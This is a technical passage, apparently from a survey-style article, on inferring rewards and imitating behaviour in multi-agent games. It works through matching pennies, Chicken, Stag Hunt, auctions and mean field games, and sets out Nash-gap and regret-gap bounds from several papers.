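The observer concludes that Row prefers tails, although Row does equally well with either action and the biggest prize in the game is for heads. If that prize rises from 3 to 7, the equilibrium condition becomes 8p − 1 = 1 − 2p, and Row plays heads only a fifth of the time. The inferred difference is now log(1/4) ≈ −1.39, so the observer infers a stronger dislike of heads because heads became more rewarding.

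### Whose payoffs determine a player's choices

Write C(x, y) for Column's payoff when Row plays x and Column plays y. Row's probability of heads solves

p C(H, H) + (1 − p) C(T, H) = p C(H, T) + (1 − p) C(T, T)

This equation doesn't include Row's own rewards. Row's behaviour changed in the example only because the game is zero-sum, so a bigger prize for Row is a bigger loss for Column. If Row's prize rises to 7 while Column still loses only 3, Row keeps playing heads a third of the time, and Column goes from playing heads a third of the time to a fifth.

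*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) discusses a set of laboratory games that Ochs designed around this fact. Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Row gets X for up and left, 1 for down and right, and nothing otherwise. Column gets 1 whenever Row gets nothing. Ochs set X to 1, 4 and 9. In equilibrium Row plays up half the time in all three games, and Column plays right with probability X/(X + 1), which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Maximum entropy IRL would infer that Row is indifferent between up and down in every game. Applied to Column in the last game, it would infer a preference for right of log 9 ≈ 2.2, although left and right give Column the same expected payoff. X equals the odds that Column plays right, so an observer can recover it exactly, but only by knowing to look for Row's reward in Column's behaviour.

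*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) finds that single-agent IRL recovered rewards much less accurately than a game-theoretic method, and suggests that randomised strategies are part of the reason.

People often don't randomise as the theory requires. Ochs's subjects chose up more often as X increased, which Goeree and colleagues explain by a mixture of noisy choice and risk aversion. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar experiments in which Row should play each action half the time but one action carries a much larger prize. When Goeree and Holt had American subjects play such a game once, 96% of the Row players chose the action with the larger prize. In earlier experiments with repeated play, the share was roughly 59% to 64%.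 When Leng and colleagues had subjects at Tsinghua University play 50 rounds with Goeree and Holt's payoffs, the share was within three percentage points of one half.

Maximum entropy IRL would turn a choice frequency of 96% into a reward difference of about 3.2, and any frequency within three points of one half into a difference of at most 0.12. The payoff table was the same, so none of this gap comes from the rewards on offer, though some may come from repetition and some from the subjects. Among people who chase their own largest payoff, the single-agent method gets the direction of a preference right, but the size it reports depends heavily on how they think about their opponents. Methods that model noisy play on both sides try to separate the size of the preference from the effect of that thinking.

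### The case for the single-agent method

The observer in the opening game went wrong partly by mistaking deliberate randomising for noise. An observer who instead assumes that Row plays optimally against Column's actual behaviour correctly infers that heads and tails are equally good for Row. This describes Row's induced MDP, the problem Row faces while Column's policy stays fixed. It has one state and two actions, each worth 1/3, or 0.6 when the prize is 7.

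A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in that player's induced MDP. Fu and colleagues base an algorithm on this equivalence, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction. The observer first estimates every player's policy from the recorded play, for example by behavioural cloning. Then, for each player in turn, the observer fixes the other players at their estimated policies and runs an ordinary IRL algorithm on the resulting MDP. The output is one reward function per player.

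The reduction is attractive mostly for computational reasons. Many game-theoretic methods have to solve for an equilibrium each time they adjust the rewards, and some work only if the equilibrium is unique. The reduction needs only a one-agent solver and can handle games with many equilibria. It is also easy to adapt. For example, *MA-UITD* (2026) keeps the player-by-player structure but uses a prediction of what each player believes the others will do. It then searches for rewards that make the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, given that belief.

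Fu and colleagues' guarantees depend on what they call utility matching. Suppose an IRL algorithm infers a reward function from a demonstrator, and a solver then finds an optimal policy for it. The two algorithms are ε-utility matching if the new policy and the demonstrator's earn within ε of each other under every reward function in a given class. This rules out inferring zero reward everywhere, because every policy would then be optimal, including policies that earn far less than the demonstrator's under other reward functions.

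By their Theorem 4.1, if utility matching holds in every player's induced MDP, the observed joint policy has a Nash gap of at most ε under the inferred rewards. To prove this, let π be an optimal policy for player i's inferred reward function when the others play as observed. By utility matching, π and player i's observed policy earn within ε of each other under that reward function. No policy earns more than π, so player i can gain at most ε by deviating from its observed policy. The same holds for every other player.

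The opening game does not meet the theorem's assumption. Row's mixture is optimal only under rewards where heads and tails tie, and then always playing heads is optimal too. But if the reward were 1 for heads and 0 for tails, always playing heads would get 1 and Row's mixture only 1/3, so the two policies are far from matched. Fu and colleagues list maximum entropy methods among those that have the assumed property, and a maximum entropy learner would reproduce Row's one-third. But its policy is optimal only in the noisy sense, and the proof needs ordinary optimality. Under the rewards inferred earlier, with tails better by 0.69, Row could gain 0.23 by always playing tails, so the observed play is not a Nash equilibrium of those rewards. The theorem is most secure when the players don't randomise.

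Errors in the cloned policies matter as well. If each cloned policy differs from the true one by at most c in every state (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), Fu and colleagues' proof shows that the matching error grows by at most

2 (N − 1) c r_max / (1 − γ)²

for N players with rewards no larger than r_max. With two players, rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.9, an error of one percentage point adds up to 2, on a scale where the largest possible value is 10. This is a worst case. But the assumption is demanding, because c has to cover every state, including states for which there may be no recordings.

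### Why the stronger guarantee covers only one-shot games

Theorem 4.1 is about observed play under inferred rewards. Someone who plans to use the inferred rewards needs assurance that players who optimise them will end up close to an equilibrium under the true rewards. Theorem 4.2 gives this assurance for one-shot games. If each player adopts a policy that is optimal for their inferred reward when the others keep their observed policies, the Nash gap of the resulting joint play is at most 2Nε larger than that of the observed play. This bound holds for any true rewards in the class considered.

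The proof swaps the observed policies for the new ones, one player at a time. In a one-shot game, the other players can affect a player only through its payoffs. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains every payoff function they could produce, so utility matching applies whatever the others do. Each swap then changes a player's payoff by at most ε, so all N swaps change it by at most Nε. The best payoff a player could get by deviating depends only on the other N − 1 policies, so it changes by at most (N − 1)ε. These two changes add up to less than 2Nε.

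In a Markov game, the other players also affect which states occur, so the first step fails. Utility matching holds in the MDP that the observed policies induce, but that MDP changes when another player switches policy.

A decomposition in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* shows where the damage occurs. Write J(π) for a player's expected total reward when everyone follows the learned policies π, J(π, φ) for its total when it alone makes some deviation φ, and π^E for the experts' policies. What the player gains by deviating is

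J(π, φ) − J(π) = [ J(π, φ) − J(π^E, φ) ] + [ J(π^E, φ) − J(π^E) ] + [ J(π^E) − J(π) ]

The last bracket is the ordinary gap in value, which one-agent methods can make small. The middle bracket is at most zero if the experts are at an equilibrium. The first bracket compares how the learned policies and the experts would respond after the deviation. If the deviation leads to states the experts never visit, the recordings don't limit this term.

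In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) bound the Nash gap of cloned policies in two-player zero-sum games. The bound is a coefficient multiplied by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded games. The coefficient measures how much more often a state would come up if one player switched to a best response against the clone than it does in expert play, and it is infinite if the switch leads to a state the experts never reach. They also prove that for any method that works only from recordings, not just cloning, there is a game in which the Nash gap stays above a fixed level however much data the method has, even if it knows the transition probabilities.

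Asking the experts how they would act in those states does help. One of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms reaches a Nash gap of ε with on the order of 1/ε⁸ queries, or 1/ε⁴ for a variant that can call a separate program to compute best responses. But an observer of rival firms or wild animals can't ask such questions, and the reduction, which starts from cloned policies, has no other way to fill in the missing behaviour.

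### Keep-Away, Chicken and auctions

Fu and colleagues tried the reduction on a Markov game called Keep-Away, although it has no strong guarantee there. An agent tries to reach a landmark on a plane while an adversary tries to push it away. Each game lasts 25 steps. They compared the reduction with behavioural cloning and with MA-GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish copied behaviour from the experts' and rewards the copies when the network classifies them as expert behaviour. The table gives averages over ten runs.

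| | Nash gap | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| **Random play** | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |
| **Cloning** | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| **MA-GAIL** | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| **Reduction** | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |

Fu and colleagues regard the three methods as roughly equal. The Nash gaps support this, but under the reduction player 1's return is 2.66 worse than the experts', with a standard deviation of 1.90 between runs, while the other two methods come within 0.1. This may be because the players reached a different equilibrium. The adversary has an extra incentive to stay near the landmark, so the game is not exactly zero-sum, and its equilibria can have different values. The true Nash gap may also be larger than the estimate, because Fu and colleagues estimated it by training each player further and measuring the improvement,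 which can miss better deviations.

Keep-Away tests how well a method copies the players' behavior. Fu and colleagues did not compare the inferred reward functions with the true ones, because there is no obvious way to measure how close they are in a game with continuous states.

Chicken is a small enough game to compare them directly. Fu and colleagues gave the algorithm the equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, and let each driver's inferred reward depend only on that driver's own action.

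| Outcome | True rewards (driver 1, driver 2) | Inferred rewards (driver 1, driver 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 0, 0 | 0.255, −0.233 |
| **1 swerves, 2 goes straight (observed)** | −1, +1 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **1 goes straight, 2 swerves** | +1, −1 | −0.245, −0.233 |
| **Both go straight** | −10, −10 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The observed outcome is an equilibrium of the inferred rewards, as Theorem 4.1 guarantees. It is also the best outcome for both drivers, so the conflict that defines Chicken has disappeared. Fu and colleagues call the result a cooperative game. Under the inferred rewards, a crash is as good for driver 2 as any other outcome.

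The algorithm is right about the induced MDPs. Driver 1 does better by swerving against a driver who goes straight, and driver 2 does better by going straight against a driver who swerves. But each driver faces only one opposing action in the observed equilibrium, so the data provide evidence about only one row or column of that driver's payoff table. The method fills in the rest by assuming that the opponent's action makes no difference. Where the opponent randomises, as in the opening game, the method recovers a weighted average of the rows. In the driving game, the assumption leads to the wrong action for driver 2 against someone who always goes straight. The inferred driver 2 goes straight too and gets −10, whereas the real driver 2 would swerve and get −1.

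The reduction did better on auctions, at least in the version with the payoff rule built in. Each of four bidders draws a value for the item from a normal distribution, with means of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 respectively, and bids a fixed multiple of that value. To make the payoffs differentiable, Fu and colleagues let the chance of winning rise smoothly with the bid, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. This version recovered the mean values fairly accurately in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots.

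The transfer test described earlier lowered the other three bidders' means by 1 and let them settle into a new equilibrium. The version that inferred only the item's value earned almost as much as a fully informed bidder. Its results also varied far less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for the neural-network reward function and 0.117 for the old strategy.

An idealised first-price auction shows why one number is enough. Let W(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. A bidder who values the item at v picks b to maximise (v − b) W(b), and setting the derivative to zero gives

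v = b + W(b) / W′(b)

W(b), the probability that a bid of b wins, depends only on the rivals' bids. The observer can see those bids, and so can infer the bidder's value from each bid. If two rivals each bid at random between 0 and 1, then W(b) = b², and a bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If one rival leaves, W(b) becomes b and the same bidder's best bid drops to 0.3, but a cloned strategy would still bid 0.4.

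This calculation treats the rivals as part of the environment, just as the reduction does, but its answer still holds when the rivals change. This is because, unlike in Chicken, the observer already knows how the other players' actions affect the payoff and only has to find v. The neural network had to learn this effect from play in which the rivals' behaviour never changed.

### A standard for rewards that survive new opponents

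Fu and colleagues' standard, player-agnostic rationality, has a precise form. Write R̂ᵢ for player i's inferred reward function and Rᵢ for the true one, and let R(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) stand for the total reward those policies earn. The inferred rewards meet the standard with error ε if, for every player i and all possible policies π₋ᵢ of the others,

| max over πᵢ of R̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max over πᵢ of Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

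Besides being too weak, because it ignores which action achieves the maximum, the definition is too strict in another respect. Adding 5 to all of a player's rewards changes no decision in any game, but it shifts the first maximum and so violates the standard. A measure closer to the purpose would take a policy π̂ᵢ that is a best response under the inferred rewards and ask what it costs under the true ones:

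max over πᵢ of Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Under the rewards inferred in Chicken, this loss is zero for both drivers against the opponents they were observed with. If the opponent does the opposite, the loss is 1 for driver 1 and 9 for driver 2.

In the opening game, it would help to observe Row against a series of opponents who play heads with different fixed probabilities q. Suppose Row best-responds to each. Heads earns 4q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q, so Row switches from tails to heads when q passes 1/3. If the prize is 7, Row switches at 1/5. From the switching point, the observer can infer that matching matters twice as much to Row when the opponent plays heads as when the opponent plays tails, or four times as much with the larger prize. At equilibrium, Column plays heads with exactly the probability at which Row switches. An observer who assumed equilibrium could therefore draw the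 same conclusion from Column's play alone, but would have to give up the single-agent view.

### When strategic response can be ignored

If we only want to predict how a player will act against the same opponents behaving the same way, the induced MDP is the right model, and the reduction's weaker guarantee is the relevant one. For other questions, treating the other players as part of the environment is safest when the player is too small for anyone to respond to, like a trader in the crowded market that Lin and colleagues describe. They cite a study that used rewards from one-agent IRL to classify high-frequency trading algorithms in the stock market, but they would not extend the approach to cryptocurrency.

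Mean field games formalize the idea of a large crowd by replacing the other players with the distribution of the whole population over states, called the mean field. At an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the mean field, and the mean field results from everyone following that policy. One player's deviation has no effect on the mean field, so each player does face a one-agent problem.

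An earlier method treated the whole population as a single agent, applying one-agent IRL to an MDP whose state is the mean field and whose reward is the population's average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* that this is valid only if the players are fully cooperative. Otherwise the inferred rewards can be biased, because self-interested players generally don't maximise the average reward.

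A traffic example shows the bias. Drivers choose between a motorway that always takes one hour and a back road that takes kx hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. If k is 0.8, the back road is faster even when everyone takes it, so everyone does. An observer who reasons about individual drivers correctly concludes that k is at most 1. An observer who assumes that the population minimises average travel time, (1 − x) + kx², concludes that k is at most 0.5, because only then is the average lowest at x = 1. The second observer therefore underestimates how much drivers slow each other down. Chen and colleagues' method, which infers rewards from individual behaviour, recovered the rewards better than the population-level method in their non-cooperative simulations.

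Even in a large crowd, a new toll or tax affects everyone at once and shifts the mean field, so an observer has to work out the new equilibrium to predict what any one driver will do. Copying has a similar problem if the whole population adopts the copy, because small errors change the crowd that everyone is responding to. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), the known bounds for imitation in mean field games grow exponentially with the number of steps.

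In small games, an observer can ignore how players respond to one another if each has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is dominant, so a rational bidder's bid reveals its value and the observer needs no model of the rivals. Bergerault and colleagues prove a similar result for imitation in Markov games. If the experts' policies are dominant and each cloned policy has an average error of at most ε over the states the experts visit, the Nash gap is at most of the order of nε/(1 − γ)² for n players. This holds even if the experts never visit some states, because an expert's policy remains a best response however the other players' copies behave there.

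## What one observed equilibrium leaves undetermined

The reduction turned Chicken into a cooperative game partly because it let each driver's inferred reward depend only on that driver's own action. Allowing rewards to depend on everyone's actions does not solve the problem. Even if an observer knows the rules of the game and every player's complete policy, and is right that these policies form a Nash equilibrium, many reward functions still fit those policies. Depending on which one is correct, the game can have different other equilibria, and a player can respond differently to a different opponent.

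### Which rewards fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi call the collection of all fitting rewards the feasible reward set. Given an observed equilibrium π, a joint reward function R = (R₁, …, Rₙ) belongs to the set if, for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ),

where both values use the rewards R. This is the usual equilibrium condition, except that the policies are now known and the rewards are not.

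The other players' policies π₋ᵢ are the same on both sides. The condition therefore compares player i's options only against opponents who behave exactly as observed. If the equilibrium is deterministic, it amounts to a simple rule for player i's Q-value at each joint action:

- If everyone takes the observed action, Qᵢ equals Vᵢ(s).
- If only player i departs from it, Qᵢ is at most Vᵢ(s).
- If anyone else departs from it, Qᵢ can be any number.

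(Freihaut and Ramponi also give an explicit formula, which sets Qᵢ equal to Vᵢ(s) in the last case. Their definition does not require this, and the formula would exclude their own examples below.)

Most joint actions fall under the last case. With three players and four actions each, a player has 64 rewards in every state. The equilibrium condition depends on only four of them, so the other 60 can take any value. In a one-agent problem with four actions, the optimality condition depends on all four rewards.

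More data will not shrink the set. Freihaut and Ramponi do bound the number of samples an observer needs to estimate it, if the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator can generate transitions from any state. For deterministic equilibria the number is of the order of

γ² R_max² |S| M / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states, M the number of joint actions and ε the error allowed. M doubles with every extra player who has two actions. But even a perfect estimate leaves the observer with the whole set to choose from.

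### Two wrong readings of a Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. Suppose each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, 1 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

An observer sees the hunters go after stag together every day. A reward table fits this behaviour if it meets two conditions:

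R₁(stag, stag) ≥ R₁(hare, stag)
R₂(stag, stag) ≥ R₂(stag, hare)

In an earlier version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give two tables that do, shown here as candidates A and B.

| Outcome | True rewards | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag (observed)** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **1 hunts stag, 2 hunts hare** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **1 hunts hare, 2 hunts stag** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
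| **Both hunt hare** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under candidate A, stag is the better choice for each hunter whatever the other does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Candidate B also removes that equilibrium, but it adds two in which one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. When hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, hunter 1 gets −1 and would get −10 by switching, while hunter 2 gets 2 either way. Candidate B therefore mostly rewards doing the opposite of the other hunter, much like Chicken, whereas the true game rewards doing the same.

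Suppose an engineer trains two robots on candidate B, and they settle on the equilibrium in which robot 1 hunts stag and robot 2 hunts hare. Under the true rewards, robot 1 gets 0 every day and could get 1 by hunting hare. If this goes on forever, its discounted loss adds up to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Robot 2 could also gain 1 a day by joining the stag hunt, so the Nash gap is 10.

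Candidate A does no such damage in the original game. Its only equilibrium is the observed one, so robots trained on it would have a Nash gap of zero. But with a new partner who always hunts hare, a robot trained on candidate A would keep hunting stag and get 0, when hunting hare would have earned it 1. The Nash gap does not detect this error because it measures only the joint policy that the inferred rewards produce.

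The new equilibria under candidate B depend on a tie. The equilibrium in which hunter 2 hunts hare differs from the observed play only in hunter 2's action. Candidate B fits the data only if, when hunter 1 hunts stag, stag is at least as good for hunter 2 as hare. The new equilibrium requires hare to be at least as good as stag, so the two must be equal. One-agent IRL has the same weakness, since the zero reward function fits any behavior by making all actions tie. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin rules out such ties.

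In games, however, a margin is not enough. Suppose that candidate A is the truth and the observer infers the ordinary Stag Hunt rewards instead. Hunting stag together is strictly best for each hunter under both tables, so no tie is involved. But the inferred game has a second equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. Under candidate A, a hunter in that position gets −1 and could get 0 by switching, so the loss is again 1 a day, or 10 in total. This cannot happen with one agent, because an agent that optimises the inferred rewards will reproduce the observed policy whenever that policy is strictly the best one under them.

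### When one mismatch lasts forever

Freihaut and Ramponi's Proposition 3.4 shows this for a Markov game in which a single bad choice has permanent effects. Two players each choose left or right once. If both choose left, they get 3 and 2, respectively. If both choose right, they get 2 and 3. After either match, both players receive 1 at every later step. If their choices differ, both get 0 immediately and at every later step. The game has an equilibrium where both choose left and another where both choose right, and the observer sees only the first.

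The proof uses inferred rewards that resemble candidate B. Under these rewards, both players choosing left is an equilibrium, as it must be, and so are both kinds of mismatch, but both choosing right no longer is. If the players settle on one of these three deterministic equilibria at random, they mismatch two times out of three. Under the true rewards, a mismatched player could have gained at least 1/(1 − γ) by matching. The expected Nash gap is therefore at least 2/(3(1 − γ)), or about 6.7 when γ is 0.9.

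The proof shows that fitting the data does not by itself prevent an algorithm from choosing a bad reward function. The proposition is worded more broadly, to cover any algorithm that picks a non-constant reward function from the feasible set. Some feasible rewards are safe in the original game. If an observer infers a reward of 1 for each player's observed action and 0 for everything else, the observed play is the only equilibrium. But these rewards just restate the policy, so the observer learns nothing from them about what the players want. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one.

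The researchers also simulated the left–right game. In each of 10,000 repetitions, an algorithm picked rewards that fit the observed equilibrium, and the researchers listed the equilibria these rewards created. They then chose one at random and measured how much a player could gain by deviating from it under the true rewards. The inferred rewards created new equilibria that players could exploit. How often this happens must depend heavily on how the algorithm picks rewards, since in the first step a mismatch can become an equilibrium only through an exact tie. When the observed players chose noisily, no new deterministic equilibria appeared.

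A single equilibrium can still be enough for some purposes. Freihaut and Ramponi had two agents walk to their goals on a three-by-three grid, inferred rewards from their behaviour with a wide-margin rule, and then changed the grid. Behavioural cloning still did reasonably well when some upward moves began to fail half the time, but when an obstacle was added, the cloned agent 1 never reached its goal. The inferred rewards gave a smaller Nash gap than cloning in the changed grids, especially with more data, although cloning did better in the original grid when data were scarce. One equilibrium was probably enough here because rewards in this game come mainly from reaching a goal, so it matters less that the data don't determine how agents would respond to unusual opponents.

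### What seeing every equilibrium would add

Freihaut and Ramponi also define a smaller feasible set, which keeps only the rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this adds two conditions from the equilibrium in which both hunt hare:

R₁(hare, hare) ≥ R₁(stag, hare)
R₂(hare, hare) ≥ R₂(hare, stag)

Candidate A fails them because −1 is less than 0, and candidate B because −10 is less than −1.

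The game also has an equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag half the time. Stag then averages 1, the same as hare. For hunter 1 to be indifferent in this way, the rewards must satisfy

R₁(stag, stag) − R₁(hare, stag) = R₁(hare, hare) − R₁(stag, hare)

Hunter 1 therefore gains as much from matching a partner who hunts stag as from matching one who hunts hare. The data still do not determine the size of this gain, or any bonus that depends only on the partner's action. Neither affects hunter 1's best response to anything the partner might do, as long as the gain is positive.

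The smaller set does not always help, because its rewards preserve every true equilibrium but can also add false ones. If candidate A is correct, hunting stag together is the game's only equilibrium, so an observer who has seen it has seen every equilibrium. The Stag Hunt rewards still fit that observation, even though they add a false equilibrium in which the players hunt hare.

An observer can rarely obtain the full set of equilibria. Players who have settled on one have no reason to demonstrate the others, and the observer cannot calculate them without the rewards, which it is trying to infer. Even with known rewards, as Freihaut and Ramponi point out, computing a single Nash equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is intractable.

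### Copying and the two gaps

None of this matters to someone who only wants to copy the hunters. They hunt stag every day, and doing the same is an equilibrium whichever payoff table is the true one. Copying has a similar problem in games with states that the experts never enter, but there the missing information is how the experts would act rather than what they would gain.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Swamy, Fang and Wu describe this problem in terms of a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each player. Write σ for the new mediator's policy and σ^E for the expert mediator's, which might be an earlier version of the app. Jᵢ(σ) is player i's expected total reward over H steps if everyone obeys. A deviation φ is a rule that tells a player what to do instead, given the state and the recommendation, and Jᵢ(σ, φ) is player i's total if only player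 i deviates. Then

value gap = maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ^E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

regret(σ) = maxᵢ max over φ of [ Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

regret gap = regret(σ) − regret(σ^E)

The value gap measures how much worse off a player is if everyone obeys the new app, and the regret gap measures how much the player's incentive to disobey has increased. Regret is zero at a correlated equilibrium, and it equals the Nash gap when the mediator picks each player's action independently.

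With one agent, the two gaps are equal. Regret is the best possible total minus the agent's actual total, and the best possible total cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. In games, the two gaps can differ, and either can be larger. If the expert tells both hunters to hunt stag and the copy tells both to hunt hare, the regret gap is zero because both recommendations are equilibria, but each hunter gets 1 less a day under the copy than under the expert.

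If the regret gap is zero under every possible reward function, the value gap is also zero. To prove this, Tang and colleagues consider a reward function that gives −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 for everything else. A player can always avoid the penalty by deviating, so regret equals the expected number of times the penalty occurs. If the copy and the expert have equal regret under every such reward function, the copy takes each joint action in each state as often as the expert does, so both earn the same under any rewards.

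The value gap is fairly easy to control. According to Bergerault and colleagues, when rewards are at most 1, no player's value falls by more than ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the absolute difference between the copy's discounted frequencies and the experts', summed over all states and joint actions. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1. No similar bound holds for the regret gap, even if ε is zero.

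### A perfect match with a profitable deviation

Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players have three actions each and always receive the same reward. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both players, and the game follows a path on which neither earns anything. If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the game enters a side state. There, if player 1 chooses action 2 again and player 2 chooses action 1, both earn 1 at every remaining step.

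In the side state, the expert would recommend action 3 to both players. Player 1 cannot reach the rewards alone, so nobody gains by deviating from the expert's policy. But the expert never visits the side state, so even unlimited recordings would not include this recommendation. Suppose the copy recommends action 1 to both players there. It still matches the expert's behaviour exactly in every state the expert visits, but player 1 can now earn H − 2 by deviating twice. With ten steps, the regret gap is 8.

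The deviation in this example benefits both players, so the copy is exploitable only in the technical sense that it is not an equilibrium. A copier who knows the transition probabilities can also avoid the problem by steering the game back to states that the expert visits. Freihaut and colleagues use a zero-sum game with neither feature to prove that recordings alone can be insufficient. In their game, the deviator's gain is the other player's loss. Knowing the transitions does not help, because each combination of actions in the critical state leads to a different state. Their lower bound on the expected Nash gap is 1/(1 − γ).

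### Two ways to fill in the missing behaviour

Tang and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which assume that the expert can recover from any single mistake. They measure this with u, the most that one joint action can change a player's expected total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. A small u means that the expert can recover. In the worst case, such as a car crash, u is on the order of H.

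The first remedy is coverage, which requires the expert to spend at least a fraction β of its time in every state. Behavioural cloning then has a regret gap of at most the order of εuH/β, where ε is the cloned policy's average error in the states the expert visits. If ε is 0.001, u is 2 and H is 50, then εuH is 0.1. If the expert spends a hundredth of its time in the rarest state, β is 0.01 and εuH/β is 10. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the regret gap reaches this bound, up to a constant factor, and warn that 1/β can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

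They also analyse a joint version of IRL, which treats all the players as one agent. It repeatedly looks for a reward function that separates the expert from the copy, then retrains the copy on it. Its bound on the value gap is of order εH, compared with εH² for cloning, but the bound on the regret gap is εuH/β for both. Practising in the game shows where the copy's policy leads, but not what the expert would have done in states reached only when a player deviates.

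| Method | Requirement | Order of the regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural cloning** | Expert visits every state | εuH/β |
| **Joint IRL** | Expert visits every state | εuH/β |
| **MALICE** | Expert visits every state | εuH |
| **BLADES** | Expert answers questions | εuH |

MALICE weights each recorded state by its frequency under a deviation divided by its frequency under the expert. It then trains the copy to do well under the worst deviation. States that are rare in the recordings but easy for a deviator to reach therefore count for more. The bound does not contain β, partly because ε now means the weighted error. The weights can be as large as 1/β, so a copier may need far more data to make this error small.

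BLADES does not need coverage. It plays the copy against every possible deviation, asks the expert for recommendations in the states that come up, and trains the copy on them.

Both algorithms loop over all deviations, and Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions, a deviating player has four options in each state: obey, do the opposite, always take the first action or always take the second. Twenty states give 4²⁰ deviations, about a trillion. Tang and colleagues left practical versions to later work, and their bounds do not give the number of recordings a copier needs to reach a given ε.

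### How much expert data copying takes

Freihaut and colleagues supplied the first such numbers, for two-player zero-sum games. With N recorded games, A actions for the player who has more of them, and probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap of the cloned policies is at most

C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √( |S| A log²(2|S|/δ) / N )

C, the coefficient from the previous section, is large when best responses to the clone lead to states that are rare in the recordings. If C rises from 1 to 50, the copier needs 2,500 times as much data for the same guarantee.

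C depends on the clone, so the learner cannot know it in advance. Freihaut and colleagues expected that, with unlimited data, C would approach a second coefficient, which uses best responses to the experts' own policies and so depends only on the experts. If they are right, cloning should work whenever this second coefficient is finite.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to prove that a clone can match an expert's recorded play and still be exploitable. In the first state, player 2 alone chooses between a safe state, where neither player earns anything, and an arena, where they play a version of Matching Pennies that favours player 1. Player 2 would lose to the expert in the arena, so it never goes there. The recordings therefore don't show how player 1 mixes its actions in the arena, and a clone of player 1 has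 to guess. If it guesses badly, player 2 can profit by entering the arena.

The experts' own coefficient is finite in this game because no best response to an expert leads to the arena. But every method that uses only recordings has an expected Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60 in some version of the game, however much data it has. The coefficient that matters is the larger C_max, which takes the worst case over all policies that a copier might end up with and also counts states that a player would visit only to exploit a bad copy.

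The same game gives a lower bound on the data required. If two versions of the game have arena payoffs that differ by about ε, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of play in the arena. If only one in every C_max recordings reaches the arena, this requires on the order of C_max/ε² recordings.

| | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε |
|---|---|
| **Recordings only: behavioural cloning** | H⁴ \|S\| A C_max² / ε² |
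| **Recordings only: minimum for any method** | C_max / ε² |
| **With questions: MURMAIL** | H¹² \|S\|⁴ A⁵ / ε⁸ |
| **With questions: MAIL-WARM** | H⁷ \|S\|³ A³ / ε² |
| **With questions: minimum for any method** | 1 / ε² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Cloning already has the best possible dependence on ε, so a better algorithm could improve on it by at most a factor that depends on C_max and the size of the game. If C_max is infinite, a copier needs different data. It can be hard to tell whether C_max is infinite, because it is difficult to calculate even for simple grid games.

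In every round, MURMAIL, from the earlier paper, trains a new opponent to reach the states where the copy differs most from the expert, then queries the expert there. Freihaut and colleagues replaced this with a single round of exploration. MAIL-WARM fixes one player at the expert's policy and trains the other, with an artificial reward, to reach each state at each step. It then plays a random mixture of these exploring policies, records what the expert does, and clones the recorded behavior. It repeats the process with the players' roles swapped. It never uses the true rewards. When ε is 0.1, 1/ε⁸ is 100 million and 1/ε² is 100, though the other factors in the table are also large.

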